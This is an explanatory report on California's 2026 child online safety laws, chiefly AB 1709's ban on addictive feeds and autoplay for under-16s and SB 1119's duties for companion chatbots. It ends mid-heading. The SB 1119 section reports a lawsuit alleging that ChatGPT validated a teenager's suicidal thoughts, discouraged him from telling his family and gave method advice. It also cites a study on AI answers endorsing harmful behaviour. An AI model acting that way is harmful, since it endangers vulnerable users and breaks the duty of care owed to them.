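# California's September 2026 child online safety laws compared with other rules in the US, the EU and Canada

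## What did California sign in September 2026, and who calls it the strictest?

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed 13 laws on how children use social media, AI chatbots and school technology. Two drew most of the attention. Assembly Bill 1709 (AB 1709) bars platforms from autoplaying videos for users under 16 or giving them an addictive feed, which is a stream of other people's posts or videos that software chooses using stored data about the user or the user's device. Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119) sets safety duties for companion chatbots when the user is under 18. These chatbots are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. The other laws cover damages for injured children, privacy, age checks, toys, school devices, digital literacy and images of child abuse.

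The legislature had sent its last bills to Newsom on 31 August. According to *California Legislation* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he had until 30 September to sign or veto them, and any bill he left alone would have become law without his signature. A month earlier Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a suit in which California and other states accused it of knowingly damaging teenagers' mental health. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in Sacramento, reported the settlement alongside the new laws. Its article *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) described AB 1709 as perhaps the most controversial of the 13. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had asked Newsom to veto it. The chatbot law had wider support, including from OpenAI,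 the maker of ChatGPT.

### The thirteen laws

CalMatters, the Chinese news agency Xinhua and the regulatory news service MLex all count 13 laws. Liu and Alajaji (2026) counted 12 in *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans*, written for the EFF a day after the signing. Press accounts mostly describe the smaller laws by subject and omit their bill numbers. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) took its list of subjects from the governor's office: children's privacy, age assurance, school-issued devices, student data, digital wellness, and altered or AI-generated material that depicts child sexual exploitation. Three bills, AB 2246, AB 1159 and SB 1128, fit those subjects and became law on or about the same day. The evidence that they belong to the package is this match of subject and date.

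Most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them, unless they carry an urgency clause or set their own date, according to *SB 1128* (2026), a page on the legislative tracking service GovBuddy. In the table, "General rule" means 1 January 2027, unless the act sets a different date.

| Bill | Subject | Who it covers | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1709 | Ban on addictive feeds and autoplay | Users under 16 | 1 January 2027 (the act sets no other date) |
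| SB 1119, "Adam's Law" | Companion chatbots | Users under 18 | General rule |
| AB 2 | Damages from large social media companies that injure a child | Children | General rule |
| AB 2246 | New design code for services that children are likely to use | Children | General rule |
| AB 1159 | Privacy of student data | School pupils and students in higher education | General rule; higher education from 1 July 2027 |
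| SB 1128 | Take-home school devices | Kindergarten and transitional kindergarten pupils | 2027–28 school year |
| AB 2071 | Digital literacy | School pupils | General rule |
| AB 2298 | Digital literacy | School pupils | General rule |
| Probably AB 1856 | Wider age-assurance duties | Users of all ages, whom services sort by age | General rule |
| Probably SB 867 | Four-year moratorium on toys with AI chatbots | Children under 16 | General rule |
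| Number not reported | Wider duties on companies to act on child abuse material | Children whom the material depicts | General rule |
| Number not reported | Altered or AI-generated material depicting child sexual exploitation | Children whom the material depicts | General rule |

The last two rows may describe a single law, since CalMatters mentions the first and Xinhua the second. Either way, the press accounts leave at least one of the 13 laws undescribed. The bill numbers for age assurance and toys are inferred from the match between what each bill proposed and what the reports say a signed law now does.

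Newsom also signed AI laws that month that are not part of the children's package. Earlier in the same week, he signed two laws on standards for independent auditors of AI tools, which CalMatters mentions separately. On 30 September he signed a larger AI package, which covers workplace surveillance, dismissals based on automated decisions, clinical software, digital watermarks and gene synthesis, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). AB 1609, a law on customer service chatbots that Frankfurt Kurnit lists next to SB 1119, is not part of the children's package either.

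Summaries of the package also need checking against the acts. MLex's *California governor signs state's Age-Appropriate Design Code into law* (2026) attributes a rule on addictive features for under-16s to the design code, but that rule is in AB 1709. According to GovBuddy's summary of SB 1128, the state education department will develop model policies on devices, but the enacted text on the same page provides only for a website with resources and guidance. The CalMatters headline about "banning teens" is too broad, because AB 1709 does not cover 16- and 17-year-olds and lets younger teenagers keep accounts that have no addictive features.

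### The California laws they build on

Almost all of the package builds on earlier measures. In 2022 California passed a design code that, as the Governor of California (2024) later summarized it, required platforms to consider the best interests of child users and to set privacy and safety protections by default. AB 2246 repeals and replaces that code. Frankfurt Kurnit reports that the new version drops the mandatory data protection assessments that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had held unconstitutional.

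The direct predecessor of AB 1709 is SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act of 2024. It prohibits a service from providing an addictive feed to anyone under 18 unless the service has verifiable parental consent or does not actually know that the user is a minor. The exception for lack of knowledge narrows on 1 January 2027, when companies must begin making a reasonable determination of whether a user is a minor. SB 976 also limits the notifications that minors receive.

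Under SB 976, parents could allow children under 18 to have personalised feeds. AB 1709 removes that option for under-16s but keeps it for 16- and 17-year-olds. From January 2027, California therefore prohibits personalised feeds for under-16s even with a parent's consent, and for 16- and 17-year-olds unless a parent consents.

Newsom signed SB 243, an earlier law on chatbots, on 13 October 2025 as part of a children's package described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* calls SB 243 the state's first attempt to regulate chatbots. Companies must tell users that an AI companion is not a real person, keep a protocol for offering help when a user raises suicide or self-harm, and take reasonable measures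 to keep sexually explicit material from minors. The act also gives people injured by a violation a private right of action, meaning they can sue without waiting for a public prosecutor.

After legislators weakened SB 243, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Mothers Against Media Addiction withdrew their support and backed AB 1064, a much stricter competing bill. It would have allowed minors to use a companion chatbot only if the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging a child to self-harm. Newsom vetoed it in the same month, saying that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors' use of the technology. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, blamed the tech lobby and promised to bring the bill back with its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan (Contra Costa News, *Governor signs social media warning label and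 nudification legislation*, 2025).

Bauer-Kahan also co-wrote SB 1119, the 2026 law that resulted from that second attempt. It takes a different approach from the vetoed bill: minors may use companion chatbots, but the companies that offer them have duties about how the chatbots behave. SB 1119 is therefore milder in its basic design than a bill the California legislature had already passed, which weakens any claim that it is the strictest chatbot law.

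### The age signal, step by step

A rule for under-16s requires a way to tell who is under 16. California uses the Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), which Newsom signed together with SB 243. It moves the job of determining a user's age from the individual app to the device. With AB 1709 added, the procedure works as follows.

1. Someone sets up an account on a phone, tablet or computer, and the operating system asks for the user's age or date of birth.
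2. The operating system places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. The user downloads an app and opens it. From 1 January 2027 the app's developer must then request the bracket, through a software interface that answers in real time.
4. The operating system or the app store sends back the bracket. This message is the age signal. A developer that receives it counts in law as knowing the user's age range.
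5. A platform that AB 1709 covers must check the user's age in this way before it switches on an addictive feed or autoplay. If the signal does not settle the matter, the platform falls back on the age determination that it makes under SB 976.

Every later step in the chain depends on the age that the account holder declares in the first, so nothing is verified in the ordinary sense. AB 1043 does not require an identity document or a face scan. Ungovr, a site that tracks such laws, classes the methods in the proposed extension of AB 1043 as a device signal and self-declaration. Even so, the legislature used the word "verify" for the fifth step, as shown in the text of the act reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026), and the governor's office spoke of "age verification" when it announced the 2025 package.

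How much this matters depends on who sets up the device. If a parent enters the child's true date of birth, the system improves on the old one, in which a child could give every app a false birth year. If a ten-year-old sets up the device alone and claims to be 30, or borrows an older relative's tablet, every app receives the signal for an adult.

AB 1043 had a second gap because it covered apps but not web browsers, which people also use to reach social media. AB 1856, which Ungovr still listed as a proposal in July 2026, would extend the signal to browsers and websites. CalMatters reports that one of the 13 laws "expands and revises" age-checking requirements, a description that closely matches AB 1856.

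Google and Meta supported the act, according to MediaPost's *Newsom Signs California Age 'Assurance' Law*, which also pointed out that three other states had gone further. Utah, Texas and Louisiana had passed laws that require app stores to verify ages and to block a minor's download unless a parent approves, neither of which California requires.

### Who claims what

The New York Times described California's 2026 laws as "some of the strongest" in the country, a modest claim, since several states could share that description. Supporters, including Common Sense Media and the legislators who wrote SB 1119, have also made claims about how the laws rank. Before the signing, California Courts Newsroom's *California passes bills relating to child use of social media platforms, chatbots* (2026) reported that the bills' authors hoped to set standards for other states. A law can do that by being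 easy to copy, even if it is not strict.

Newsom tends to emphasize California's leadership. The 2025 announcement presented the state as a national leader in protecting children, and the announcement of 30 September 2026 called several of the new workplace laws "first-in-the-nation". The first law of its kind is not necessarily the strictest, since a later state can copy it and tighten it. MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) quotes the governor's statement on the September package, in which he said that protections must keep pace with innovation and made no comparison with other states.

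Some of the best support for calling AB 1709 the strictest comes from an opponent, the EFF. Liu and Alajaji call the law a functional ban on social media for people under 16. The EFF argues that the definition of an addictive feature is so broad that few services could comply and still serve younger teenagers. If that proves right, the law is stricter in effect than its wording, which expressly permits accounts without addictive features. But it would be a design rule, and much milder than a ban, if platforms built a version without those features for under-16s. The outcome depends on what platforms do, and none of them had to comply before January 2027.

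### Seven tests of strictness

"Strictest" has no legal definition, and a law can be strict in some respects but not others. The laws of different states and countries differ most in seven features.

1. The age covered. AB 1709 protects users until they turn 16, while SB 1119 and SB 976 protect them until 18. A higher age is stricter, other things being equal, though they seldom are.

2. Ban or default. A ban applies whatever the user's family would prefer. A default setting applies only until someone with permission changes it. AB 1709 contains a ban on addictive features, whereas SB 1119's time limits for chatbots, one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, are defaults.

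3. Whether a parent can waive the rule. This differs from the second test, because a prohibition can have a parental exception, as SB 976 does. A rule that no parent can lift binds companies more tightly. It also takes a decision away from parents, which some supporters of child safety laws would count as a fault.

4. The age check. Laws range from accepting whatever age a user types in, through signals from a device and estimates from a face, to demanding identity documents. California's device signal sits near the lenient end of that range, since it passes on a declared age.

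5. Penalties, and who may sue. Only the Attorney General or a local public prosecutor can enforce AB 1709, and the same holds for the new design code. AB 2 works differently: a social media company can owe statutory damages, a sum that the law fixes in advance so that nobody has to prove the exact loss. A large maximum fine may frighten a company less than a smaller sum that thousands of families can claim.

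6. The companies covered. AB 1709 applies to any site or app that offers addictive features as a significant part of its service, with exceptions for services such as cloud storage and consumer reviews. AB 2 applies only to social media platforms with more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. A severe rule that reaches five companies and a gentler one that reaches five thousand are hard to put in order.

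7. Whether the law is in force. Some laws have a start date years away, and others are subject to an injunction, a court order that stops the state from enforcing them. A prohibition that no one can enforce protects no child, however severe its wording. AB 1709 itself binds no platform until 1 January 2027.

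## What does the ban on addictive feeds and autoplay for under-16s require?

The definitions in AB 1709 (chapter 183 of California's statutes of 2026) determine how much the act restricts a 15-year-old. They are long and, in places, loosely worded.

### Addictive features, addictive feeds and covered platforms

The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, names two addictive features, an addictive feed and autoplay. The Attorney General may add others by regulation. The act describes all of them as "psychologically exploitative features" that aim to maximize engagement and foreseeably lead to compulsive use. The more natural reading is that the legislature has already decided that addictive feeds and autoplay fit this description, so it limits only what the Attorney General can add. A platform might argue instead that the description is an extra test, and that a prosecutor would have to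 prove that the platform's own feed meets it.

An addictive feed is a site or app, or part of one, that shows several items which users made or shared, and that recommends, selects or ranks them using information about the user or the user's device. Partial reliance on such information is enough. A feed escapes the definition if it meets any of seven conditions, alone or in combination:

1. The platform does not keep the information linked to the user or device, and the information does not concern what the user did with earlier posts.
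2. The information consists of search terms that the platform does not keep linked to the user or device.
3. The information consists of privacy or accessibility settings that the user chose, technical details of the device, or a device signal about whether the user is a minor.
4. The user expressly asked for a particular item or for posts by a particular author, or asked the platform to block or prioritize them. The platform may not choose among them using other information about the user, and audio and video must not start by themselves.
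5. The items are direct, private messages between users.
6. The item comes next in an existing sequence from the same author or source, and does not play automatically.
7. The platform has to select the item in order to comply with the act or its regulations.

The act applies to covered platforms, which are sites and apps that offer an addictive feature as a significant part of their service, regardless of their revenue or number of users. It exempts cloud storage, consumer reviews, and services on which people interact only through commercial transactions.

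The act may reach beyond social media. An addictive feed has to consist of things that users made or shared, which excludes a film service's catalogue. Autoplay has no such limit, and the act does not define the word. On a literal reading, a streaming service that starts the next episode by itself could be a covered platform. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 30 June, the planned amendments would have confined the act to social media and to services that the Attorney General names. The enacted definition has no such restriction. However, the act's opening findings discuss only social media, so a court might well read autoplay more narrowly.

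### What a 15-year-old's account may still contain

The table applies the definitions to the parts of an ordinary social media account. Some entries are interpretations of the law's text that no court or regulator has confirmed yet.

| Part of the account | Under 16? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts, newest first | Yes | The user asked for those authors |
| The same posts, ranked by what the user has liked | No | The ranking uses earlier interactions |
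| Posts by strangers, picked from viewing history | No | This is the standard addictive feed |
| A list of popular posts, identical for everyone | Yes | It uses no information about the user |
| Search results | Yes | The platform may not keep the search terms linked to the user |
| Direct messages | Yes | Exempt |
| The next part of a creator's series | Yes | The user has to press play |
| Videos that start by themselves | No | Autoplay |
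| Endless scrolling | Yes | The Attorney General could add it |
| Notifications | Yes | The Attorney General could add them; SB 976 has its own limits |

The entry on endless scrolling contradicts much of the press coverage. Lecher gave infinite scroll as an example of a tool that platforms must stop offering to under-16s, and LAist's *CA legislature passes bill on addictive social media for younger kids* (2026) listed both infinite scroll and notifications. Neither is in the enacted definition. The error probably arose because the spring version of the bill named notifications and "endless scrolls", and the findings in the final act still mention both as features that platforms use to hold attention. Findings give the legislature's reasons and impose no duties. Unless the Attorney General adopts a regulation on the point, a platform may let a 14-year-old scroll indefinitely through posts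 from followed accounts.

Services that people browse by topic face a harder problem. A user who picks "football" from a list of interests gives the platform information about herself. If the platform stores that choice and uses it to fill a feed, it seems to be providing an addictive feed. The fourth exception applies only if she asked for particular items or a particular author, creator or poster. It is unclear whether a discussion group with thousands of contributors counts as any of these.

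### Remove the features or delete the account

A platform that does not offer under-16s accounts without addictive features must delete the account of any user under 16 and the personal information associated with that user. The act provides no notice period, no appeal, and no right to save photographs or messages first. The company decides whether to offer such accounts, and a parent cannot require it to provide one.

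The rule may not cover people who watch without signing in, because the act defines a user as a California resident who "accesses or seeks to create an account". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research group, raised this problem while the bill was still a ban on accounts. EPIC (2026) pointed out in a June 2026 letter that platforms can track signed-out visitors through their devices and personalise what they see. SB 976, the 2024 law on addictive feeds, closes part of this gap because it covers anyone who uses a service.

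### The age check and its fallback

Adults who want a personalised feed go through the same age check as children, although the device sends the age signal in the background. According to the California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), the Senate changed the signal's age brackets to match the state's consumer privacy law, and one boundary falls at 16. A platform can therefore learn whether a user is under 16 without learning their date of birth.

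Age determination under SB 976 is only a fallback, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee said spares platforms from checking the same person twice. The Attorney General has until 1 January 2027 to adopt the SB 976 regulations, which can set acceptable methods for determining age.

SB 976 sets its age threshold at 18, while AB 1709 sets it at 16. An age check that shows only that a user is under 18 therefore cannot distinguish a 15-year-old, who is not allowed an addictive feed, from a 17-year-old whose parent has agreed to one. The regulations could solve this, but if they don't, a cautious platform would probably treat both users as under 16.

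The spring bill also allowed platforms to use age-check data only to determine eligibility, required them to keep it as briefly as possible, and barred them from using it for advertising. The enacted act omits those limits. SB 976 separately requires companies to delete information from the fallback check immediately after use, unless another law requires them to keep it.

### Penalties

For each affected minor, a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a knowing violation and up to $25,000 for a negligent one. A platform that gave addictive feeds to 10,000 Californians under 16 could therefore face a penalty of up to $500 million if it did so knowingly, or up to $250 million if it was negligent. The maximum for knowing violations affecting 340,000 children would be $17 billion, about the most that Meta agreed to pay in its settlement with the states.

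These are maximum penalties, and the court must consider the platform's size, how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and whether the platform tried in good faith to comply. The act sets no penalty for a violation that is neither knowing nor negligent. A platform that receives a signal that a 12-year-old is an adult, and has no reason to doubt it, would therefore have a good defence. A platform that ignores a signal that a user is 13 to 15 would have almost no defence, because the law treats it as knowing the user's age range.

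### The e-Safety Advisory Commission

AB 1709 also creates a commission of seven unpaid members. The governor appoints four, and the Attorney General and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one each. (Common Sense Media, which sponsored the bill, said there would be five members when it announced the signing.) Members need expertise in a field such as paediatrics, child psychology, platform design or education, and at least one must have experience in LGBTQ+ civil rights or LGBTQ+ youth policy. The commission may advise on how accurate and private age checks are, on harmful design, and on how age limits affect different groups of young people. It must report to the legislature and the governor every year.

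The commission's powers shrank as the bill advanced. In *Lowenthal Introduces Assembly Bill 1709 to Ensure Stronger Protections for Children Online*, Assemblymember Lowenthal's office described a commission that would help implement and enforce internet safety law. In the final act it is "purely advisory". In August the Senate removed a clause under which the Attorney General would have made regulations in consultation with the commission. Only the Attorney General can add addictive features or widen the definition of a covered platform, and has no duty or deadline to do either.

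### Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds

AB 1709 stops applying when a user turns 16, leaving only SB 976, which has an exception for parental consent. SB 976 has no separate ban on autoplay, so a platform can turn autoplay on for a 16-year-old without asking the user or a parent.

SB 976's limits on notifications also cover the younger group. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not send this group notifications between midnight and 6 a.m., or between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays from September to May. However, courts have blocked parts of SB 976. EPIC's list of the provisions that had survived by June 2026 includes the limits on feeds, the age checks and the private-mode setting, but not the notification hours.

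### From a ban on accounts to a ban on features

Josh Lowenthal, a Democratic Assembly member, introduced AB 1709 in February 2026 as little more than a declaration that California should set a minimum age for social media accounts. LegiScan's *CA AB1709* (2026) and the successive digests on CalMatters show that an amendment on 19 March turned it into a ban on accounts for under-16s, similar to Australia's law. Amendments in April added the commission and the penalty amounts. The Assembly passed this version on 28 May by 76 votes to 0.

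Even then, Lowenthal's office denied that the bill would cut children off from social media, arguing that they could still join platforms without addictive designs and that companies could change their designs. EPIC read the bill as barring under-16s from any platform that offered an addictive feed to anyone as a significant part of its service. Under that reading, a company that switched off the feed for children but kept it for adults would still have had to remove the children. An Assembly committee had assumed that companies could offer youth accounts without a feed, but EPIC found nothing in the bill that allowed this.

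EPIC sent its objections to the chair of the Senate's privacy committee on 18 June and offered to support the bill if the committee amended it. Besides raising the constitutional risk, EPIC argued that a ban on accounts gives companies no reason to redesign their products. It said companies would remove the children they could find, while children who got around the ban would use the adult version with no protection. EPIC wanted the state to regulate the features directly.

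By the hearing on 30 June Lowenthal had agreed to do so, and the new text appeared on 9 July. After further amendments in August, the Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 on 31 August, and the Assembly accepted the changes the same day. The next day EPIC (2026) wrote that it had worked with lawmakers and youth safety advocates to amend the bill. The timing supports that account, but EPIC was not alone. The committee's analysis attributes the amendments to the concerns of stakeholders in general, and quotes objections from the ACLU's California affiliate, the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky and the Trevor Project, a suicide prevention group for LGBTQ+ young people.

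EPIC also got less than it had asked for. The legislature adopted the ban on features and the Attorney General's power to extend it. It also placed the age check just before a user receives an addictive feature, which is close to EPIC's proposal that platforms not check ages when people open accounts. But the act does not follow EPIC's requests to put the rules inside SB 976, keep addictive features off for users of every age until they asked for them, ban nagging people to turn them on, and have no parental exception for 16- and 17-year-olds. EPIC had also warned against presenting a rule on design as a ban, because judges might then treat it as one. The chapter is still titled "Covered Platform Age Restriction", and one of its findings still defends a minimum age for social media use.

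### Is it still a ban?

EFF still considered the bill effectively a ban after the rewrite. In July, EFF (2026) argued that the definition of an addictive feed covers virtually every working recommendation system, because it includes feeds that use the accounts a user follows, the posts they like and the interests they state.

The text supports EFF on likes and probably on stated interests, but EFF is only partly right about follows. A platform may show a 15-year-old posts from the accounts they follow, but it may not use the list of those accounts to suggest others. The remaining service is limited, but people can still post, follow friends, search and send messages.

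Lowenthal's answer, as LAist reported it, was that platforms can be "good actors" and keep serving young people if they remove the features. He compared the law to requiring children to wear helmets when cycling, but the comparison holds only if companies keep offering young people their platforms. EPIC likewise praised the act for preserving access to digital spaces. Both replies describe what the law permits, whereas EFF is predicting what companies will do. EPIC's own June letter contains some evidence for EFF's prediction. It reported that companies in Florida were complying with a similar law by deleting or suspending underage accounts and leaving the features in place. Florida is an imperfect guide, because California expressly lets a company switch off the features for under-16s alone. But at least one sponsor seems prepared for companies to exclude under-16s. On the day the Senate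 voted, James Steyer of Common Sense Media (2026) said that companies must design their products for children's safety or they "cannot offer them to children".

Meta objected on other grounds, with a spokesperson telling the Associated Press that it also uses personalisation to deliver age-appropriate content to teenagers (ABC News, *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids*, 2026). The third exception addresses much of this objection, because it lets a platform use a device's signal that someone is a minor to decide what to show. The platform may not combine that signal with a record of what the teenager likes to watch.

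EFF's second complaint is about privacy. It expects platforms to demand identity documents or face scans, which would create stores of sensitive data and end anonymity for adults too. It adds that systems that estimate age from faces have made more errors for some races and genders than for others. Lowenthal replied that the check happens on the device, so in most cases nobody will have to show a government document. He is right about the first step, because the signal passes on an age that someone typed in. EFF's concern is stronger for the fallback, whose methods depend on the Attorney General's regulations. A company that could owe $25,000 per child for negligence may also decide that the signal is too weak to trust. But EFF exaggerates when it says platforms are liable every time a child gets through, because the penalties apply only to knowing or negligent violations.

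The last objection comes from EFF (2026), which argued when it asked for a veto that young people use recommendations to find communities and an audience for their own speech, and that losing them would most hurt vulnerable teenagers who lack support offline. EPIC had made a similar point about LGBTQ+ teenagers in its case against the account ban, but the two groups disagree about whether an account without a personalised feed preserves enough of these benefits. Search and follows are less useful to teenagers who don't already know what to look for, and a list of generally popular posts is unlikely to help them much. Young people would lose less of their own audience than EFF implies, because AB 1709 restricts the feeds that under-16s receive and does not stop a platform from recommending a 15-year-old's posts to adults.

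## What must AI companion chatbots do for users under 18?

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family sued OpenAI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) summarizes the complaint, which alleges that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him extensive advice on methods. After the suit, OpenAI announced that it would let parents link their accounts to a teenager's, switch off features such as memory, and be notified if the system detected acute distress. SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", makes several similar measures mandatory.

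Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, but halted the effort after child safety and civil society groups objected to its content and to bypassing the legislature. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, the 2025 chatbot law, had condemned an OpenAI initiative as an attempt to hijack that law and make it very hard to strengthen, according to his office's *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*. Padilla's bill for the act, SB 1119, and its Assembly twin, AB 2023, nevertheless built on the abandoned measure's framework. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) shows that AB 2023 went to the inactive file on 30 August at Padilla's request. SB 1119 passed the next day, 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly.

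### Which chatbots the act covers

SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. The definition depends on what a system can do, so a chatbot may qualify even if its maker sells it as a homework tool. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis of the act by two lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, therefore predicts that the act will cover some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly committee took the same view and named ChatGPT and Gemini.

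The exemptions cover customer service bots, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response. They also cover universities that offer a chatbot only for education and employers that offer one only to their staff. Schools below university level have no such exemption.

A company can avoid most of the duties by refusing users under 18. It must still check ages and publish a description of how it does so, and it faces the act's penalties if it fails. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) therefore overstates the exemption when it reports that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the bill because the company does not allow minors.

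### Age checks

An operator can either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. Under the second option, the chatbot would stop after two hours a day for each adult until the operator actually knew that the user was an adult, and the limits on what the chatbot may say would remain even then. A general-purpose service that people use for work is unlikely to choose this option.

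The age check works as it does under AB 1709. It uses the device's age signal first and the standard in SB 976 as the fallback. Eichen and Leong report that the Attorney General's proposed regulations under SB 976 would accept facial age estimation, government identification, and cryptographic methods that confirm only whether someone is a minor, but would reject a user's own statement of age.

As a result, a chatbot's app receives whatever age someone entered when setting up the child's phone, while a child who opens the same chatbot in a browser may have to show their face or a document. Extending the signal to browsers would narrow this difference. Many state chatbot laws, Eichen and Leong point out, protect minors only once the operator knows or has reason to know their age. California's act is still stricter, because an operator cannot avoid its duties by not asking users' ages.

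### Risk assessment before release

From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, lists four kinds of harm that the assessment must cover:

- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
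- a highly offensive intrusion on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The "reasonable child" standard measures psychological harm by its effect on an ordinary child, so it may not cover harm to an unusually vulnerable one.

The operator must summarize its test results, describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks and research it used, and name any outside experts it consulted on new methods. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. It must then take reasonable steps against the risks it found and record those steps. The public sees only a child safety policy, which describes the protections at a high level.

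Nobody has to approve a chatbot before release, so the operator designs the tests and judges the results. The law's text ties the assessment to releases, although GovBuddy's summary describes it as annual. A chatbot already on the market on 1 July 2027 needs no assessment until its operator materially changes how it works or performs. This delay will be short for large chatbots, because their makers often replace the underlying models, but a small companion app that never changes could go without an assessment indefinitely.

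### When a child is in danger

Every operator that allows children to use its chatbot must have a written crisis protocol to reduce the risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child. The service must give timely support and a clear referral to a suicide hotline, a crisis text line or a similar service.

Further duties apply if the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm. Lecher reported that an operator must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat. The enacted text requires the operator to do at least one of two things:

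- If the child's account is linked to a parent's, notify the parent as soon as practicable, unless doing so risks serious harm to the child, and tell the child about the notification.
- Give the child a streamlined way to reach 988, the national crisis line, or an equivalent service.

An operator that connects the child to 988 has complied, even if a parent's account is linked and the parent is not told. The version before the Assembly committee in July was stricter. By default, the operator had to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if the child's account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered. There is a case for the final version, since some children are in danger because of their parents and others may stop confiding in anyone if they expect a report home. But it gives parents a much weaker guarantee than the news reports suggested.

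If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed "based on the child user's conversations" with the chatbot, it must also notify a parent if practicable, whether or not any account is linked. The quoted phrase could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations, or that the conversations led to the harm. For at least three years, the operator must keep records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it, in a form that others can use, and it may not delete the account.

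The duty to keep records also begins when an operator notifies a parent of an imminent threat, but not when it only connects the child to a crisis line. This wording gives an operator that wants to hold fewer records a reason to prefer the crisis line, although those records could later be important evidence for a family.

### Fourteen kinds of output

Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

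1. Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use, disordered eating, or physical or severe emotional harm to others.
2. Trying to diagnose or treat a health condition, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device built for that purpose.
3. Engaging in obscene or sexually abusive material with the child.
4. Depicting the child or anyone else in such material, including in a sexual deepfake.
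5. Discouraging the child from telling a professional or a suitable adult about a health or safety concern.
6. Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often.
7. Claiming to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion.
8. Asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of keeping up the relationship.
9. Carrying advertising in the chat that breaks the act's advertising rules.
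10. Expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child.
11. Claiming to understand the child because of a special or unique relationship.
12. Encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.
13. Praising or flattering the child out of proportion to the context.
14. Encouraging the child to get around parental controls or hide their use of the chatbot.

The act expressly allows a chatbot to give age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe situations.

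"Reasonable measures" is a standard of care, so one bad answer does not prove a violation if the operator had tested for the problem and built sensible defences. The foreseeable-capability test in AB 1064, the vetoed bill, would have been much harder to meet with a system whose answers vary between conversations.

Some items on the list are easy to test. An auditor can repeatedly ask a chatbot whether it is conscious and count how often it says yes. Flattery is harder to test, because the same compliment may suit a child who has finished a difficult project and be excessive for one who has completed an easy task. The Assembly committee's case for a rule against excessive agreement rested partly on a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, which found that AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human answers did. However, the final wording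 covers only praise and flattery, and a chatbot can endorse such behaviour without either.

The rule on emotional support lets a chatbot comfort an upset 14-year-old as long as it does not encourage her to depend on it. The committee's analysis quotes research in which users valued companion chatbots for their constant availability and freedom from judgement. A cautious operator may still make its chatbot less sympathetic than the act allows, because nobody can sue it under the act for offering too little sympathy.

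Operators must also periodically tell children, in language suited to their age, that they are talking to an AI system, and give them reminders about their usage.

### Defaults that only a parent can change

| Setting | Under 16 | 16 and 17 |
|---|---|---|
| One continuous session | One hour at most | One hour at most |
| Total time per day with one operator's chatbots | Two hours at most | Two hours at most |
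| Push notifications | Off | Off |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Off | Off, unless the operator has effective safeguards |
| Parent's power to block the chatbot | Required | Not required |

A parent with a linked account can adjust each of the first four settings, including removing the time limits. Without a linked account, nobody can change them. Operators must promote the parental controls, for example through reminders and tutorials. From 2028, they must also test every two years whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

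The memory rule is the most complicated of these. Persistent memory means using earlier conversations in later ones. It does not include information that the service needs to keep the child safe, identify the user or apply preferences such as educational settings. For 16- and 17-year-olds, the sensible reading is that an operator may switch memory on by default if it has controls that stop memory from weakening its safety measures. Those controls might stop the chatbot from returning to topics the operator has identified as risky, or limit the length of exchanges. The concern is that a chatbot that remembers months of dark conversations may gradually reflect the child's outlook more and follow its safety training less.

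Teenagers aged 16 or over may also reopen an old conversation, provided the operator does not use stored conversations to build a lasting profile of them. The act has no matching provision for younger users, so a 15-year-old may need a parent's permission to continue an earlier conversation. Permission would not be needed if continuing an old chat never counts as memory, but then the provision for older teenagers would be unnecessary.

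### A 15-year-old with no linked parent

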